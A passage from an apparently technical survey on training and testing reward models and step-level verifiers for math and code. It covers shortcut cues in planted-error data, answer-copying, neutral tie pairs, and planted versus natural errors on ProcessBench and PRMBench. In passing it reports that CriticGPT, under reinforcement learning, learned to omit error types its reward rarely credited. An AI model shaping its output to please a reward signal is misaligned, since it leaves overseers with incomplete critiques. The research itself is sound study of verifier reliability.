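A verifier that can rank a pair without seeing the question may not be using a shortcut, because some errors are visible in the solution alone. 12 × 8 = 98 is wrong in any problem, and so is a step that contradicts the one before it. Other errors can be found only by comparing the solution with the question. If a solution begins "there are 8 boxes with 12 pens in each" and the question gives different numbers, the solution can still be consistent with itself. A verifier that can reject that solution without the question must be responding to something other than the error.

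Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much four existing verifiers depend on the question and on different parts of the solution. They altered the input and measured the absolute change in the score, plotting the distributions of these changes without giving averages. For a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, removing the question shifted scores least, substituting another problem's question shifted them moderately, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones shifted them most, especially on GSM8K. When they cut parts of the input instead, removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer shifted scores most.

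They also used the altered inputs for Best-of-N. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the two Skywork verifiers and a much weaker Llama model for the other two. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's averages for these settings don't match those scores.

| What the verifier reads | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama outcome model, N = 8 | Llama process model, N = 8 |
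|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one sample | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The Skywork verifiers added only two or three points to begin with, so small differences between their rows mean little. The Llama results are clearer. Both verifiers kept roughly three-quarters of their improvement over a single sample without the question, so most of the information they used to rank solutions was in the solutions themselves.

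Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge coherence and make little use of the question, but the results for swapped questions don't fit the second claim. Swapping the question would not affect a verifier that ignored it, yet it eliminated the Llama verifiers' entire improvement. Deleting the question probably does less harm because solutions tend to restate the relevant facts. And when the numbers in a question change, a correct solution usually becomes incorrect, so a good verifier should change its score a lot. The verifiers do seem to compare the solution with the question when they have one, though they can still rank solutions fairly well without it.

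### The pull of the stated answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* found that language models tend to copy the stated answer when they answer a question after reading a finished chain of reasoning. When the chain ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting its last third lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points. Without that line, accuracy dropped by 4 points.

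Another experiment varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately:

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Accuracy of the 3B model | Accuracy of an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Sound | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupted reasoning with a right answer barely affected either model, though a verifier is supposed to reject such flawed positives. Sound reasoning with a wrong answer harmed both models far more, even though they could have taken the right answer from the steps.

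Larger Qwen2.5 models gave the wrong answer less often when sound reasoning ended with a conflicting final line. The 7-billion-parameter model gave it 59% of the time, the 14-billion model 6% and the 32-billion model 1%. By 32 billion parameters, removing the answer line also made almost no difference to how corruption affected the model. Size is not the only factor, since two other 14-billion-parameter models gave the wrong answer 30% and 48% of the time. A more forceful final line raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate to 100%, while moving the wrong answer to a heading above the question lowered it to 2%.

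These experiments test readers of chains, not trained verifiers, and copying a stated answer makes more sense when answering a question than when checking a solution. The paper suggests that process reward models may reward steps for agreeing with the stated answer, but it does not test any. The outputs of Xu and colleagues' verifiers changed a lot when the steps were removed and only the final answer remained, so those verifiers must have been using the steps as well. Still, many of the verifiers described so far have between one and eight billion parameters, the range in which the stated answer influenced readers most.

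### Giving both solutions the same traces

A developer can try to generate corruptions with fewer surface cues. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether statements from mathematics papers are true, using 3,026 pairs of a true statement and a corrupted one. Their generator constrains the wording so that both statements keep the same structure, and they argue that a model therefore can't use surface cues to tell them apart. They support this only indirectly, by showing that accuracy on a balanced test rose by 34 points with these pairs but by only about 10 with an equally large set made by ordinary prompted rewriting.

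The 10-point figure is approximate because Cheng and colleagues reconstructed it from old logs. About half of the 34-point gain came from the model learning to finish with a verdict, which it had failed to do for 38% of statements before training. When it gave a verdict, its accuracy rose from 48% to 64%. The trained model called 79% of the false statements false, but it also called 51.5% of the true ones false. On a benchmark with only corrupted statements, one measure of success rose from 40% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues discount that result because a model can achieve it by saying "false" more often. Verifiers therefore need to be tested on both the correct and the corrupted halves of the pairs.

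Another remedy is to pass both solutions through the same rewriter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *RATE* to measure what reward models respond to. To measure the effect of a positive tone, for example, they have GPT-4o rewrite a negative film review to make it positive, then rewrite that version to make it negative again, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, so comparing the positive rewrite with the original review would also measure the effect of fixing typos. Typos are corrected in both rewrites, so they don't affect the comparison.

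To build training pairs this way, a developer could have a language model corrupt a sound solution y and then repair the corrupted version:

- flawed half: Re(y, flawed)
- sound half: Re(Re(y, flawed), sound)

Here Re(y, w) is the model's rewrite of y to make it correct or flawed, as w specifies. The pair no longer includes the original solution.

Reber and colleagues prove that the unwanted changes cancel on average under two assumptions. The changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the property being measured. Planting and repairing errors may well violate the first assumption. For example, a model that repairs a step might explain it more fully than the original did, which would make length a cue again. The repair may also fail, so the developer has to check the repaired solution as carefully as the flawed one.

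Matching length is simpler. The flawed solution should be longer than the correct one about as often as it is shorter, and by similar amounts. In the linear model from earlier, these differences then push the weight on length in opposite directions and roughly cancel. A developer can generate several corruptions of each solution and keep those that balance the lengths. Padding the shorter solution is riskier because the filler can become a cue. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, replacing the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." made a 7-billion-parameter model reverse the sign of its answer in 94 of 100 cases.

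Training can also correct for length. Zheng and colleagues add a term λρ² to the loss, where ρ is the correlation between a step's score and its length, and λ is a weight. A second network learns the part of the score that length explains. In Best-of-16 with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their full method raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were about 40% shorter. Subtracting a length penalty reached only 58.2%. With two weaker solvers, the full method gained about one point. Forcing the correlation to zero can discard useful information, because if long steps contain more mistakes, a good verifier should give them lower scores on average.

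### Hiding part of the input

The hypothesis-only test also works on matched pairs. A developer trains a separate classifier on only part of each pair and checks whether it can pick the sound solution. If that part contains no cue, accuracy should be close to 50%.

| What the classifier sees | What accuracy well above 50% would mean |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | The answers give the label away |
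| Lengths and numbers of steps only | The edits change length in a consistent direction |
| Steps before the first error only | The editor changed more than it should have |
| Solutions with every number hidden, where only numbers were corrupted | Wording or formatting gives the label away |
| Full solutions without the question | For misread questions, an editing trace; for miscalculations, possibly real checking |

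With 400 held-out pairs, random guessing will usually give an accuracy between 45% and 55%. A smaller set could miss weak traces that matter when combined.

This test measures which cues are available in the data, but a verifier may not use all of them. A developer therefore also needs Xu and colleagues' method, which alters the input to a trained verifier to measure which cues it uses. Results from altered inputs are harder to interpret, because a verifier trained on complete solutions may behave oddly when half of one is missing.

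A classifier can also miss a cue. When two planted errors cancel, as in one version of the pen problem, a verifier can identify the flawed solution by comparing its numbers with those in the question. A test that hides either the question or the solution would not reveal this cue, because the comparison requires both.

If a test finds a cue, the developer can give less weight to the pairs that contain it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies this to SNLI by giving less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model labels confidently. That model was especially confident about contradictions containing words such as "not", "nobody" and "never". Dropping the reweighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test examples contain the same artifacts, so this is weak evidence about the method's value on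 other data. For matched pairs, the method would also give less weight to plain arithmetic errors, which a classifier can find without seeing the question.

### Pairs that should tie

All of these remedies require the developer to suspect a particular cue or find a test that exposes it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome that is meant to avoid this requirement. Crome starts from about 60,000 pairs of responses to general chatbot requests, with preference labels, and adds two kinds of training pair.

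For the "causal" pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites responses to improve or damage one quality at a time. The reward model learns to score the improved version above the original, and the original above the damaged one. These are matched pairs for general quality, and the rewriting can leave traces in them, as it can in corrupted solutions.

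The "neutral" pairs are meant to counter those traces. Srivastava and colleagues take two responses to the same question, attach an unrelated question to both, and label the result a tie. Neither response is any use as an answer to the new question, so a difference in length or formatting should not affect the ranking. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. (The formula for the total loss in the paper has an extra minus sign that would push the scores apart, evidently a misprint.)

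A short calculation shows how much a tie can do. Suppose a pair appears once with its own question and once with an unrelated one, and the verifier looks only at the responses. It has to give the pair the same score gap m both times, so its total loss is

−log σ(m) − ½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest, at 1.12, when σ(m) = 3/4, or m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Without the tie, training would keep widening the gap. A verifier that uses the question can bring the loss close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 by having a wide gap for the right question and none for the unrelated one. Ties therefore limit how much a verifier gains from cues in the responses alone and reward it for using the question, but they don't remove those cues completely.

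Before the final training, Srivastava and colleagues discard any added pair that an ordinary reward model already judges well. Crome thus keeps the pairs that the existing model gets wrong, while PRISM discards them. Crome's final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs involving responses to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. reWordBench repeats the test after changing the text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as adding paraphrases, typos or irrelevant code. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original was not available. All three reward models start from Gemma-2-9B and read both responses at once.

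| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out pairs from the original dataset | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

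Crome scored highest on both benchmarks but lowest, by a small margin, on held-out pairs from the original dataset. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have missed the improvement. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench.

The advantage was smaller when the reward model scored each response separately, as most verifiers do. Crome then averaged 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for RRM, but did worse than RRM on difficult chat (65.8% against 69.2%). With reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, however, Crome's lead was larger when they scored each response separately (2.6 points) than when they read both at once (1.1 points).

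The reward models trained with Crome were also better at choosing among samples. When each model chose from 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with ties in the rest. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 41.7% with RRM, while refusals of harmless prompts were about equally rare. Crome was also consistently ahead in Best-of-N on GSM8K.

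Some of the gain probably comes from information from Gemini rather than better resistance to shortcuts, since Gemini determined what counted as an improvement and wrote the new responses. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did this work, Crome's average fell to 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, both still above RRM's. The best evidence that the ties help is that Crome did worse without them than in any version that included them.

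When a sound reasoning chain and its corrupted version are paired with an unrelated question, the method labels them as tied, even though a chain that says 12 × 8 = 98 is still wrong. This discourages the verifier from checking the multiplication as much as from noticing the editor's wording. The verifier might learn to check arithmetic only in relevant solutions, which would do no harm, but the loss does not require it to.

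Ties between two versions of the same reasoning would avoid this problem. Srivastava and colleagues tried something similar, rewriting the worse response to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. This version scored highest on reWordBench, 12.5 points above RRM, although they found that the rewrites didn't match the content perfectly. Formal chains could make the match more reliable. In Chi and Wang's method, for example, a language model could turn the same logical chain into prose twice, in different words. If both versions were faithful to the chain, they should receive the same score, whether the chain was sound or flawed.

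## Do verifiers trained on planted errors catch natural ones?

Even a verifier that ignores every trace of editing can fail in use, because the mistakes developers plant differ from the ones models make. Planted errors come from a list, which misses the kinds of natural errors that nobody thought to include. *ProcessBench* didn't ask its expert annotators to sort natural errors into types, because it considered the task intractable.

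The developer also decides how often each planted error occurs and how subtle it is. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues had a language model plant bugs in the program lines that received the least attention from a code model. Bug detectors missed these bugs more often than those from two other generators.

Planted errors can also occur at different steps from natural ones. Developers often choose the step to corrupt at random, while a solver goes wrong at the steps that are hard for it. A verifier built on a similar model may have trouble with the same steps and so miss the errors there.

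Suppose a share fₜ of all errors belongs to type t, and the verifier catches a share dₜ of that type. Its overall success rate is then

Σ fₜdₜ,

summed over the types. If natural errors differ from planted ones only in their proportions, the developer can fix the problem by planting errors in realistic proportions. If the verifier catches fewer natural errors of every type, this won't help.

### Random and real bugs in code

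Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) made an early measurement of both effects in code. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, they trained a model to find and repair four kinds of small bug in Python functions: a wrong variable, swapped arguments, a wrong operator and a wrong constant. They tested the model on random bugs that a program inserted into functions it had not seen, and on 2,374 real bugs of the same kinds that they collected from the version histories of published Python packages.

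They compared several ways of choosing the training bugs. The simplest used a fixed set of random bugs, and another kept generating new random ones. In the third, a second model, the "selector", learned to plant bugs that the detector got wrong. The last version also made harmless changes to the code, such as renaming variables. The table gives results for their better type of detector. A repair counts as correct only if the detector finds both the right place and the right fix.

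| Training bugs | Correct on random-bug test | Correct on real bugs | Repaired functions recognized as bug-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random set | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| New random bugs | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Selector and harmless changes | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

All the detectors did far worse on real bugs than on randomly inserted ones, mainly because they often failed to locate the real ones. The best detector located only 33.5% of real bugs by itself. When given a bug's location, it chose the right fix for 72.0% of real bugs and 84.5% of random ones.

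The different mix of bug types explains almost none of this drop. Based on the success rates that Allamanis and colleagues report for each type, the best detector located about 84% of the random bugs, and would have located about 83% if they had occurred in the same proportions as real ones. The detector was worse at finding real bugs than random bugs of the same type, for every type. With wrong assignment operators, such as "=" in place of "+=", it located 96% of the random bugs and 20% of the real ones.

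Real bugs may have been harder to catch because the researchers took them from version histories. Programmers probably fix most bugs while testing their code, before they save a version that others can see, so the histories contain the ones that testing missed.

The selector raised accuracy on real bugs by 3 points but made almost no difference on randomly planted bugs. The detector also became more likely to flag correct code as buggy. The selector's bugs were harder to find but no more realistic. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its bugs but only 12% of real ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7% of its bugs and 17% of real ones. Some of its changes were not bugs, because they did not change what the program did.

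Allamanis and colleagues ran their best detector on popular packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings, of which only 19 pointed to real bugs. A detector can be right 70% of the time on a test where nine in ten functions contain a bug and still be impractical on ordinary code, where very few do.

### OpenAI's critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI later had people plant the bugs. Their model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that read a programming question and an answer and wrote comments on any problems it found. It is now of historical interest, but few other studies have tested planted and natural errors side by side in this way.

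Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an earlier critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the edited code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

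One test set consisted of bugs inserted in this way. The other consisted of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had marked down for a clear fault during ordinary work. These natural bugs were less severe and, as expected, easier for people to find, since a person had already found each of them. Allamanis and colleagues' real bugs were difficult because people had missed them at first. Neither collection is a fair sample of all natural errors, so a verifier's score on "natural" errors depends partly on the collection method.

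Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on natural bugs. This difference may be partly because the human critics did worse on the inserted bugs.

A comparison with ChatGPT is more informative. CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the search procedure OpenAI added later, beat ChatGPT by more on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that the model learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Its training favored this, because a comment on such an error seldom matched the bug the contractor had in mind and could count as a quibble.

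The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the two sets differently. They checked whether critiques mentioned the known bug when it had been inserted, but whether they covered all the serious problems when the bugs were natural. On natural bugs, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing power, CriticGPT found more of the natural problems and raised fewer false ones.

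Training on planted bugs therefore still helped critics catch natural ones. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unedited code, and GPT-4 graded these critics much worse on both test sets. They suspect that the ratings were too noisy. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to check the critiques against.

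OpenAI also trained classifiers on good and bad code, including the edited answers, to predict whether someone had tampered with an answer. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left few obvious traces. But the classifiers' scores were poor predictors of how well a critic would do. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Evidently, a model asked to point out the fault can use knowledge that a single score doesn't reflect.

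Two further experiments used natural errors. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

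The second experiment is closer to Best-of-N. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors tried to choose the correct solution, with or without a critique of each. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly. A model that needs many attempts to solve a problem may also be unable to recognize which attempt succeeded, and testing it on bugs inserted into easier programs would not expose this weakness.

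### Recognizing one's own mistakes

If planted errors fail because they don't resemble natural ones, making them more realistic should solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted to teach three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct themselves while solving problems, without reinforcement learning.

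The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The researchers first trained each model on correct solutions. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes of the Qwen model and of another Gemma model excluded from the main tests, then wrote a program to plant similar mistakes, such as forgetting to carry or changing a digit. They trained a second copy of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The model learned to produce that sentence and the correction, but not the error.

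The program closely imitated the models' natural errors. Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 possible errors at the point where each solution went wrong. These included the model's exact error in 95% to 99% of cases.

The recognition test checked whether the second copy acknowledged the mistake when given a solution that stopped just after its first error. The natural errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions.

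| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even Qwen, which recognized most natural errors in multiplication, corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. It raised accuracy in Sudoku by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

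Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to correct planted errors but not the context-dependent errors that they tend to make themselves. They also considered whether checking a multiplication might be as hard as doing it, but that would not explain the Sudoku results, because checking a move is much easier than finding one. The coverage test applied only to multiplication, so the larger drop in Sudoku may be partly because the planted errors there imitated natural ones less well.

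Differences in where errors occur could explain why the program produced poor training data even though it could reproduce nearly every error. Suppose a model checks each step by redoing it, and gets 95% of steps right. If a developer plants errors at random steps, the model will notice about 95% of them. But a natural error occurs at a step where the model's own calculation went wrong, so redoing it may well give the same wrong result. Consistent with this, Qwen repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error.

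How often the program produced an error may also matter, since even one match in 10,000 attempts counts as coverage. The program gave the exact error a probability above 15% in about 70% of cases for Qwen and about 30% for Gemma. Qwen also recognized far more of its natural multiplication errors than Gemma did of its own, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

These models were solvers, so the result bears only indirectly on verifiers. To recognize an error, a solver has to interrupt its own work, and most of its training solutions gave it no reason to do so. A verifier has to judge every step. It can also come from a different model, with different weak points, and be trained on direct comparisons of sound and flawed steps. But many developers build the verifier and the solver from the same base model, and then errors planted at random may teach the verifier little about the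 steps that both models get wrong.

Replacing the program with a language model might produce more natural errors, but Wu and colleagues had little success in early attempts. The mistakes were often implausible or explicitly labelled as mistakes in the models' output.

### PRMBench and ProcessBench

Verifiers can be compared on planted and natural errors using two widely used benchmarks. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add errors to correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and confident false statements. Eight categories have about 750 cases each. The ninth has 165 and contains only correct solutions, to test whether a verifier accepts different ways of solving a problem. Volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

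*ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, with no planted errors. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Three experts had to agree, and the team brought in up to two more if the first three did not. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, mostly because the experts could not agree, so the most debatable natural errors are probably missing.

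In ProcessBench, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions (23%) still reach the right answer. A verifier that only recognizes wrong answers would miss these, and could locate the errors in the rest only by chance.

The benchmarks also define and score errors differently. PRMBench's error categories include redundant steps and circular reasoning, even though a redundant step can be true. ProcessBench's errors are mathematical, logical and conceptual mistakes and missing conditions or justifications. PRMBench combines F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps throughout the solution, while ProcessBench gives credit for a flawed solution only if the verifier correctly locates the first error.

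The table shows eleven process reward models tested on both benchmarks. Most scores come from the comparison Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, and the rest come from the two benchmark papers. The last column covers only the MATH problems in ProcessBench. Numbers followed by B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Process reward model | PRMBench | ProcessBench | ProcessBench, MATH only |
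|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM-4B | 73.9 | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| R-PRM-7B | 66.8 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| Skywork-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 | 48.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 41.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
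| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |

The rankings broadly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (identical orders would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0). But much of this agreement comes from the three newest models, which lead on both benchmarks. Among the other eight, the correlation is only 0.52.

Part of the disagreement between PRMBench and ProcessBench comes from problem difficulty rather than from whether the errors are planted or natural. PRMBench uses MATH problems, while more than half of ProcessBench is olympiad problems. When only the MATH part of ProcessBench is used, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises to 0.89 for all eleven models and 0.74 for the older eight. A PRMBench score is therefore a fair guide to how a verifier ranks on natural errors in similar problems, and a weaker guide for harder ones.

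PRMBench scores can be misleading. Skywork-7B scores 65.1 on PRMBench, almost the same as the 65.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model PRISM started from. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, however, Skywork-7B scores 22.9 and the Qwen model 66.7. Skywork-7B found the first error in 18% of the flawed olympiad solutions and rejected 68% of the sound ones.

The evaluation settings may partly explain the poor results. Skywork's models give each step a score, and the ProcessBench team used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, which may work poorly on olympiad problems. PRMBench scores can also depend on settings. Song and colleagues report 65.1 for Skywork-7B in their main results but 36.2 in an analysis of bias, and they don't explain the difference.

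Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K moves the other way, from seventh on PRMBench to fourth on ProcessBench. Its training data, PRM800K, contains natural errors, which may explain its higher rank on ProcessBench. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison because the benchmark reuses solutions from that dataset. This overlap would normally raise a model's PRMBench score, so it probably doesn't explain this model's low rank there.

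Changes to a training method sometimes improve scores on both PRMBench and ProcessBench. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports higher scores on both with a different way of labeling steps, including a 22% improvement on PRMBench over labels based on sampled continuations. PRISM improved the PRMBench score but not the overall results on ProcessBench.

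Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with Best-of-8 accuracy for seven verifiers and found almost no relationship. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but the second-best Best-of-8 accuracy. But the seven accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so their order may be mostly due to chance. Best-of-8 accuracy also depends only on final answers.

### A verifier trained first on planted errors

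GPRM is the most direct test of whether training on planted errors is enough, because Zhang and colleagues trained it first on planted errors and then on difficult cases from PRM800K. The table gives scores for the four-billion-parameter version.

| Training | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| Planted, then natural errors | 73.9 | 74.3 |

A verifier trained only on planted errors can therefore catch many natural ones. This verifier did far better than Chi and Wang's, which scored 19.2 on ProcessBench after training on planted errors in logic. Adding natural errors in the second stage helped twice as much on ProcessBench as on PRMBench, but that stage also switched to reinforcement learning, so the type of error may not explain the difference.

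It is less clear how much the planted errors contributed. Zhang and colleagues do not report their starting model's performance before training. In their work on FAPO, Ding and colleagues measured a ProcessBench score of 77.1 for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model before training it as a verifier. The two teams may have used different versions of the model and different prompts. Even so, the starting model might already have been able to find most of the errors that GPRM finds.

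Comparison with a general-purpose model also suggests that PRMBench favours GPRM. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 68.8 on PRMBench and 87.9 on ProcessBench, although the PRMBench score is less precise because Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 cases. GPRM-4B is 5 points ahead of it on PRMBench's planted errors and almost 14 points behind on ProcessBench's natural ones. GPRM's training errors included contradictions and steps that drift from the goal, which are close to some of PRMBench's categories.

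GPRM also seems to judge the two kinds of error differently. When Zhang and colleagues removed the later steps it normally reads, its score after the first stage of training fell by 1.3 points on PRMBench and 16.0 on ProcessBench. They think later steps help because a strange-looking step can turn out to be a useful detour. But the later steps also include the final answer, which is wrong in most of ProcessBench's flawed solutions, so the verifier may partly be using a wrong answer as a sign of an earlier error. Testing it separately on flawed solutions that reach the correct answer would help distinguish these explanations.

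### Adding the verifier's own failures

A developer who first trains a verifier on planted errors can then look for the natural errors it still misses and add similar examples. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) did this in *SAFE* for questions that require facts from several passages. Each reasoning step must state one relation between two things, such as a person and a birthplace, and the passages must support it. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen verifier checks each step as the solver writes it and explains how to revise any step it rejects.

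The verifier first trained on correct solutions and about 7,600 examples with planted errors. The errors were structurally invalid steps, unsupported facts, wrong relations and wrong final answers. Leaving out any one of the first three categories lowered the solver's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points, so a wider range of planted errors helps.

Kwon and colleagues then looked for recurring failures in the verifier. It confused things with similar names, for example, and mishandled comparisons between numbers. A larger model labelled more examples of each problem, giving them 848 hard cases. Adding these raised the solver's accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and by 4.2 points on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The complete system gained 8.8 points over solving the questions without an external verifier.

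That is a large gain from 848 examples, but it is a gain in final answers, so it doesn't show how many more natural errors the verifier caught. Kwon and colleagues also do not report a comparison with adding 848 more planted errors of the original kinds, which would show whether the verifier benefited from examples of its own failures or just from more training data.

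## Does the skill carry over to other subjects and other models' solutions?

A verifier trained to judge one model's mathematics may do worse on another subject, such as law, or on another model's solutions. In a new subject, it may lack the knowledge to recognize a false statement, or it may detect only the errors that occur in mathematics. Even in a familiar subject, another model's phrasing or layout may mislead it, for example when it was trained on short worked answers and must judge pages of trial and error.

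Many experiments change both the subject and the model that wrote the solutions, so their results can't show which change mattered. In the R-AIRL transfer tests, for example, the verifiers judged solutions by a model they had not trained with, and in six of the nine combinations the subject was also new.

### From mathematics to law and code

*VersaPRM* includes a test in which the same model writes every solution and only the subject varies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro 16 times each. Two existing mathematics verifiers then scored the solutions, and each solution's vote was weighted by its score. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this added over plain majority voting.

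| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with a Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| All subjects except mathematics | 56.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The verifiers helped in mathematics and in the sciences that use it, but hardly at all in other subjects. Each subject had about 150 questions, and the gains in history and philosophy were at most one question.

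Broader training data largely fixed this. *VersaPRM* trained a verifier on about 84,000 solutions from 14 subjects, in which a larger Llama model had marked the first error. In law, the verifier improved on majority voting by 7.9%. To check that the verifier was not just learning the question format, the paper also compared two smaller training sets of equal size, one with only mathematics and one with a random mix of subjects. The mix did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the same model answered both, so these results support training on many subjects but are not evidence of transfer between them.

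The results are better in programming, which is closer to mathematics. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier on mathematics and another on programming, then had each choose among eight programs. These are the averages over four programming benchmarks.

| Author of the programs | One sample | Majority voting | Mathematics verifier | Programming verifier |
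|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
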